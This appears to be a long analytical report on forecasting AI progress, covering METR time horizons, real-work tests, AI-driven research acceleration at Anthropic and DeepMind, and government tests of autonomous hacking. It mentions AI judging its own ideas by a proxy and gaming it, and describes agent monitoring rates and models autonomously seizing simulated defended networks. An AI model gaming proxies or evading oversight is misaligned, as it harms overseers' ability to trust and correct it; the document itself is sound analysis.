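In February 2025, the best publicly released model had a horizon of one hour. Over the 21 months to November 2026, doubling every seven months would have raised that to 8 hours, and doubling every 4.2 months would have raised it to 32 hours. METR's result of about 40 hours is much closer to the faster rate, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Two more doublings would take the horizon from 40 hours, a working week, to a working month. That would happen in mid-2027 at the 4.2-month rate, and in early 2028 if growth slowed to seven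 months per doubling.

Some supporters of the rapid view expect the doubling time to shrink further. A person who can plan a one-year project can usually plan a two-year one, so each doubling may require less new skill than the one before. An AI able to do tasks of any length would also have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This argument is reasonable for very long tasks, but it doesn't establish when the doublings should start to speed up.

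### Too few long tasks

METR's measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to these forecasts. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By early 2026 the best models were solving nearly everything in the set, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

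Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November set goes well beyond the old ceiling, but as Faisal notes, most of its human completion times are estimates. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

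Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one curve-fitting mistake lowers recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

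For forecasting, a stable doubling time matters more than an exact horizon. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the true trend is only 1.2 doublings behind the measured one, which delays any milestone by about five months. It would be more serious if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which the reanalysis could not rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

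Doublings may also not all be equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 less impressive than it looks on the chart. Progress since then is not diminished in this way, because above 30 minutes the relationship is close to the one METR assumed.

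### From half the time to nearly always

Few businesses would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed half the time. The simplest reason to expect trouble on long tasks is that errors compound. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete nine in ten such tasks, it has to get 99.9% of the steps right.

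The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can catch and fix its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step. Programmers work this way too, often making errors and fixing them when a test fails. Long tasks are dangerous mainly when an error goes unnoticed or can't be undone, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong customer.

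Compounding errors also don't fully explain the failures METR observed. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to go wrong in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, which fits METR's finding that it never completes some tasks. A model with a long horizon can therefore still be unable to do particular short tasks.

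METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, roughly 1/280 of its 50% horizon. That figure is little more than a guess because it is so far from the data, but it gives some idea of how long 99% reliability would lag behind 50%. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same of higher success rates. If so, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about eight doublings after the 50% horizon, which is nearly three years at 4.2 months per doubling. The 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about ten months.

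On these figures, reliability lags capability by years. That is longer than many supporters of the rapid view suggest, but much shorter than the decades that supporters of the gradual view expect, so the gradual view needs further reasons for delay.

### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions, requires no knowledge of past conversations and has a result that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. The people METR times on its tasks have never seen them before, so they are more like new hires than staff who know the project. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.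 It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The way companies train AI helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards those that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts, but is harder for choosing a research project, where success may take years to recognise. The research organisation Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, and these are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

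METR's November update tested this more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. But models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

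Companies' records of their own work are the best evidence on how much the tidiness of test tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks its staff gave to AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). The 46% rate suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests.

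The gap between METR's chart and real use is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their agents complete 80% of the time in real use. Faisal reports the estimates as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for models of the same general ability gave figures 33 and 41 times higher.

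Naam's comparison has weaknesses. METR had not measured the models' time horizons, so he inferred them from scores on a general index of AI ability. Staff may also give agents vague or impossible tasks that people would fail too. And as agents get better, staff are likely to give them harder work, so a steady success rate can hide progress. Even so, only very large errors could account for the whole gap, which is more than thirtyfold.

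Whether the gap is constant matters more than its size. If the time horizon on real work is always 33 to 41 times shorter than on tests, it is about five doublings behind, or less than two years at 4.2 months per doubling. A supporter of the rapid view could accept all of Naam's figures and postpone the forecast to 2029. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more damaging to that view. Naam cites OpenAI's real-work horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued for several years, the time horizon on tests would be a poor guide to autonomous work. Four months of data from one company can't establish such a trend, though it is the figure most worth watching.

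### Does AI make experienced programmers faster?

METR also ran a trial in the first half of 2025 to study what happens when programmers use AI on their own projects. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source software they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

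The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon, so the trial is an example of a strong test score that brought no practical benefit. The developers already knew their projects very well, and they had to spend time checking and correcting code from an AI that had almost no information about those projects. They also misjudged how the AI affected their speed, which is a reason to be wary of surveys in which programmers estimate their own speed-up, including the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

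The original trial's result is now out of date. METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. METR believed the true benefit was larger, because some developers refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. Their reluctance suggests that they value AI's help, but it also means METR can no longer easily run the experiment that would best measure the speed-up.

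Both trials tested AI as an assistant to a person who stayed in charge, so neither a slowdown nor a speed-up shows whether an agent could do some of the same tasks alone.

### Tests on paid work

Giving AI work that somebody has paid for tests more directly whether it can replace a worker. Two such tests from autumn 2025 had very different results. In GDPval, OpenAI asked models for the kind of documents that professionals in 44 occupations produce, such as legal briefs and engineering designs. Experts who didn't know which was which rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's 48% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, games and architectural drawings. The best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

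The results differ largely because GDPval's tasks were more neatly defined. They came with the necessary files and specified the product to deliver, while the freelance projects were longer, often combined several kinds of file, and required the agent to check how the finished work looked. Both results predate a year of rapid progress, so neither rate describes current models.

In the newest test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its standards may be higher than most employers'.

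## AI that does AI research

The rapid view depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks investigating whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

### When self-improvement speeds up

AI companies improve their models partly by using more chips and partly by raising algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much they get out of each chip. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, or "compute". In the simplest model of self-improvement, it can also run twice as many AIs doing research on the same chips.

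Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Better algorithms enlarge the AI workforce, which speeds up research. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Because the workforce has doubled as well:

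time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Growth accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency. At r = 2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would stop this, but efficiency might rise a long way first. At r = 0.5, progress slows down even if AI does all the research, so fully automating AI research would not be enough to make the rapid view right.

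Progress can be fast today even if r is below 1, because companies keep hiring people and buying chips.

### What chips and slow experiments change

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

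Doubling labour without adding chips multiplies the pace of research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the model above, this means growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8, rather than 1. At r = 1.5, for example, growth would accelerate if research needed only labour but slow down if the supply of chips were fixed.

The bar may be lower than that, because better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a test on a small model predicts what will happen in a large one, doubling efficiency doubles the number of tests, and the bar returns to 1. But Epoch AI reports that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale. Small tests would understate the value of those innovations, so researchers would still need many chips to find them.

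Experiments also take time, however many chips a company has. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, notes that training a large model takes months and building a new data centre takes years. If no doubling can be shorter than a three-month training run, then at r = 2 the fifth doubling and every later one would take three months. Efficiency would still rise 16-fold a year. Slow experiments are therefore a good argument against an explosion, but a much weaker one against very fast growth.

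According to the site, there is also no ready-made test of whether a new model design is good. If AI judges its own ideas by a substitute measure, it may learn to score well on that measure while its real ability declines.

### How fast algorithms improve

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast efficiency has grown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that it has grown about sixfold a year, or one doubling every 4.6 months. If the total amount of research had been doubling every year, r would be about 2.6, which is above the threshold even with a fixed supply of chips.

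That calculation is too uncertain to show which row of the table describes AI research. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If efficiency had only doubled each year, r would be 1. Epoch AI also thinks better training data might account for most of the progress. Companies can buy some of that data, so the model may count gains from spending as the work of researchers.

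Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has better information about one company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. If those overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have credited chips with progress that came from algorithms.

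Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the training run for a released model is only the last step in developing it. Denain and Wu explain that companies first use chips to try ideas at different scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

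Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published the estimate alongside its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people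 only supervise, which is close to having a human on the loop. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured, but it at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic was therefore measuring itself, with its own models as the judges. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these figures.

The 26% is also a poor guide to the overall speed-up. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly but gave no help with the other 74%, the bottleneck formula would limit the speed-up to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. If Claude also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, leaving only the last 10% without help, the limit would be 1/(0.10 + 0.64/2), or about 2.4 times.

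The rise since February is more striking than the level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a thin basis for this, and the remaining tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

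Anthropic's figures on supervision may be more relevant to the move from advice to action. The company analysed over a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of the actions. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Engineers also watch their own agents, but software does nearly all the central monitoring.

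### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

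The code figures are Anthropic's own count. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Investors can sue over false statements, which gives the figures some weight, but the company also has a reason to present them favorably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan.

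More code does not mean equally more research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what an earlier figure implies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else:

researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8

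The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If extra code were of little use without more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding. To still produce eight times the code, they would need AI to make coding much more than eight times faster. That would free a lot of time for other work, which would nearly make up for the extra code being less useful.

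Researchers still need chips, so Kwa raises the researcher speed-up of 2.8 to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent, and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8. The true figure could be lower. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, and correcting for that would reduce the researcher speed-up to around 2. Staff may also make things of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on each other.

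For the 45-fold increase, the same calculation gives a 6.7-fold speed-up for researchers and a 2.8-fold speed-up overall. These results are much less reliable, because the cancelling works only for increases near eightfold and it is hard to believe that all the extra code is useful.

Research also requires judgment about what to try. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. To test judgment, it stopped real research sessions at difficult points and asked Claude to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

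### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this has made AI improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

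METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

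METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers.

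Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. If AI makes researchers faster, a sensible company will also buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips speed up progress too. Allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. This does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute, since experiments come before the final training run, but it means the feedback loop may need a growing supply of chips to keep going.

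Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's latest acceleration is in addition to the 2024 speedup.

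Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold.

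Even so, this evidence is clearly better than the evidence in Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised that survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

If Anthropic's progress has doubled because of AI, its researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute is still growing at about its old rate, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour (the square of two to three). Easy ideas are also running out sooner, which raises Cotra's guess for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve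 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI keeps adding enough research to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or in other words, if r exceeds the threshold. METR's measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

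Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind's figures on code look much like Anthropic's, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to 虎嗅网. Only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, while the rest "still need a human".

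DeepMind set the cutoff for full autonomy at three rounds of human instructions. A change that a person requested and steered over two rounds therefore counts as fully autonomous, while one that took four rounds doesn't, even if AI wrote every line. The 88% measures how often people intervene, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a rating of whole kinds of work.

DeepMind based its conclusion about speed on an internal capability index, which had risen steadily. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but that the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

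On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, cites the Financial Times as the source of the remarks and adds that Kavukcuoglu also discussed the faster pace of releases.

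Progress may have sped up since September, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company. The two statements may also be compatible. If improvements are getting harder to find, DeepMind might need more and more help from AI to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress that was no faster than before. An interview isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the index deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer figures.

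AI writes around 90% of the code at both companies, yet only one has clear evidence of faster progress. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a bad measure of how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, even though companies and newspapers cite it more than any other measure.

### Will computing power run short?

Anthropic expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research. The Decoder reports that in the company's scenario of full self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress.

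Epoch AI makes the best case that this limit will take effect. The top AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, their share may be so large that their compute can grow only as fast as factories make new chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

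The leading companies still have plenty of room to expand their computing power, because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Kwa estimates that compute is currently growing threefold a year, which by itself multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would run about five times as fast as before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

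A chip shortage is thus a weak reason to expect a slowdown in 2027 but a better reason to expect one around 2030. This timing matters a great deal to the rapid view, because progress could accelerate even with r well below 1.8 if AI takes over most AI research while companies can still triple their compute each year. If that happens only after compute growth has slowed, any acceleration will have to come almost entirely from efficiency gains, and nobody has yet measured those gains well enough to know whether they can produce it.

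## Government tests of autonomous hacking

Hacking is a good place to look for early autonomy because success is easy to check and attackers don't have to wait for airlines or hospitals to adopt AI. During 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran essentially the same experiment on harder and harder targets, giving a model a goal in a simulated computer network and leaving it to work alone. In April the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in three attempts out of ten. By December two models had broken into a much better defended network in every run they completed.

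### Time horizons for hacking

AISI also measures hacking with smaller tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single self-contained system. Like METR, AISI rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Its main measure is the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

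AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. This keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the newest models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. But it also means the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and models are still improving when they reach that limit.

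In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster trend.

AISI could not tell whether the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new trend or a one-off jump, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six once AISI lifted the cap. If time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, they would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. Mythos Preview was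 solving tasks of that length more than a year earlier, although six tasks are too few to establish its time horizon.

### The first two ranges

In a real intrusion, an attacker has to plan, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. AISI tests these skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it can measure a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours.

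AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Because it got stuck on that range's ordinary computer systems, the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

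In May AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be partly luck. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

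Sceptics and AISI itself raised a strong objection to all these results. AISI had deliberately built a way into both ranges, and the model started with network access. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The lack of defenders matters so much because it lets an AI try again after a failure, as it could with a mathematics problem. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. A competent security team might notice the first failed attempt and block any more.

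### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it first gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure important software. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many hacking tests, and its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws in software from developing exploits, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Critics who called Mythos overhyped were wrong about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the people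 who saw no difference between the two models had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The seven-month figure partly depends on the government's results, because AISI's ranges are among the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview improved most. But the model also improved a lot on tests that other groups built.

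Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

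The best-known counterexample is curl, a data-transfer tool that is among the most heavily audited software in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. This is some evidence against a leap in finding flaws, but it offers little reassurance because other AI scanners had already checked curl's code. Epoch AI concludes that they had probably found whatever Mythos Preview would have found.

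### What defenders learned

Companies with less thoroughly checked code got more out of the new models. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It usually finds five to ten a month. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

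Users disagreed about how far to trust the models' reports of security flaws. At Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the reports were false alarms, although the rate fell as the models had more information about the company's systems. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote that a frontier model's claims are wrong too often to use without review. Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare were impressed by how few false alarms they saw. One reason may be that Mythos Preview can often write an exploit to check that a flaw is real.

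In all these cases people reviewed what the AI had found, so defenders were mostly using it for decision support. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of a British government trial, describes the same limit. After the AI finds flaws, people still have to decide which ones matter and check that a repair won't break something else. Attackers have fewer such worries, because they can try another exploit if one fails and don't need approval for one that works.

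In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Dave Chismon's view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon, who works at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on security, expects this imbalance to lead to more attacks.

The early users agreed that the models worked best with an expert in charge. In May, the head of AI at XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, called a model "a brain without a body", according to Axios. The models in AISI's next test had no expert to help them.

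### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include separate office, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that blocks attacks automatically (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one.

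AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the technical report on the tests, which covered three OpenAI models. Each received one objective, to gain administrator control of the research systems, and no further help, so the models were operating autonomously.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
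| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the attack ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

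Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the first is the time taken to solve the test and the second is the time taken to build it, so the comparison doesn't show how fast human attackers would be. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so the result doesn't extend the time-horizon trend precisely.

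Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved the range, so OpenAI's models went from never solving it to always solving it within about four months. AISI notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. All the runs were also on the same network, and a model that always solves Zero Energy might always fail on a different one, as GPT-5 always failed on some of METR's tasks.

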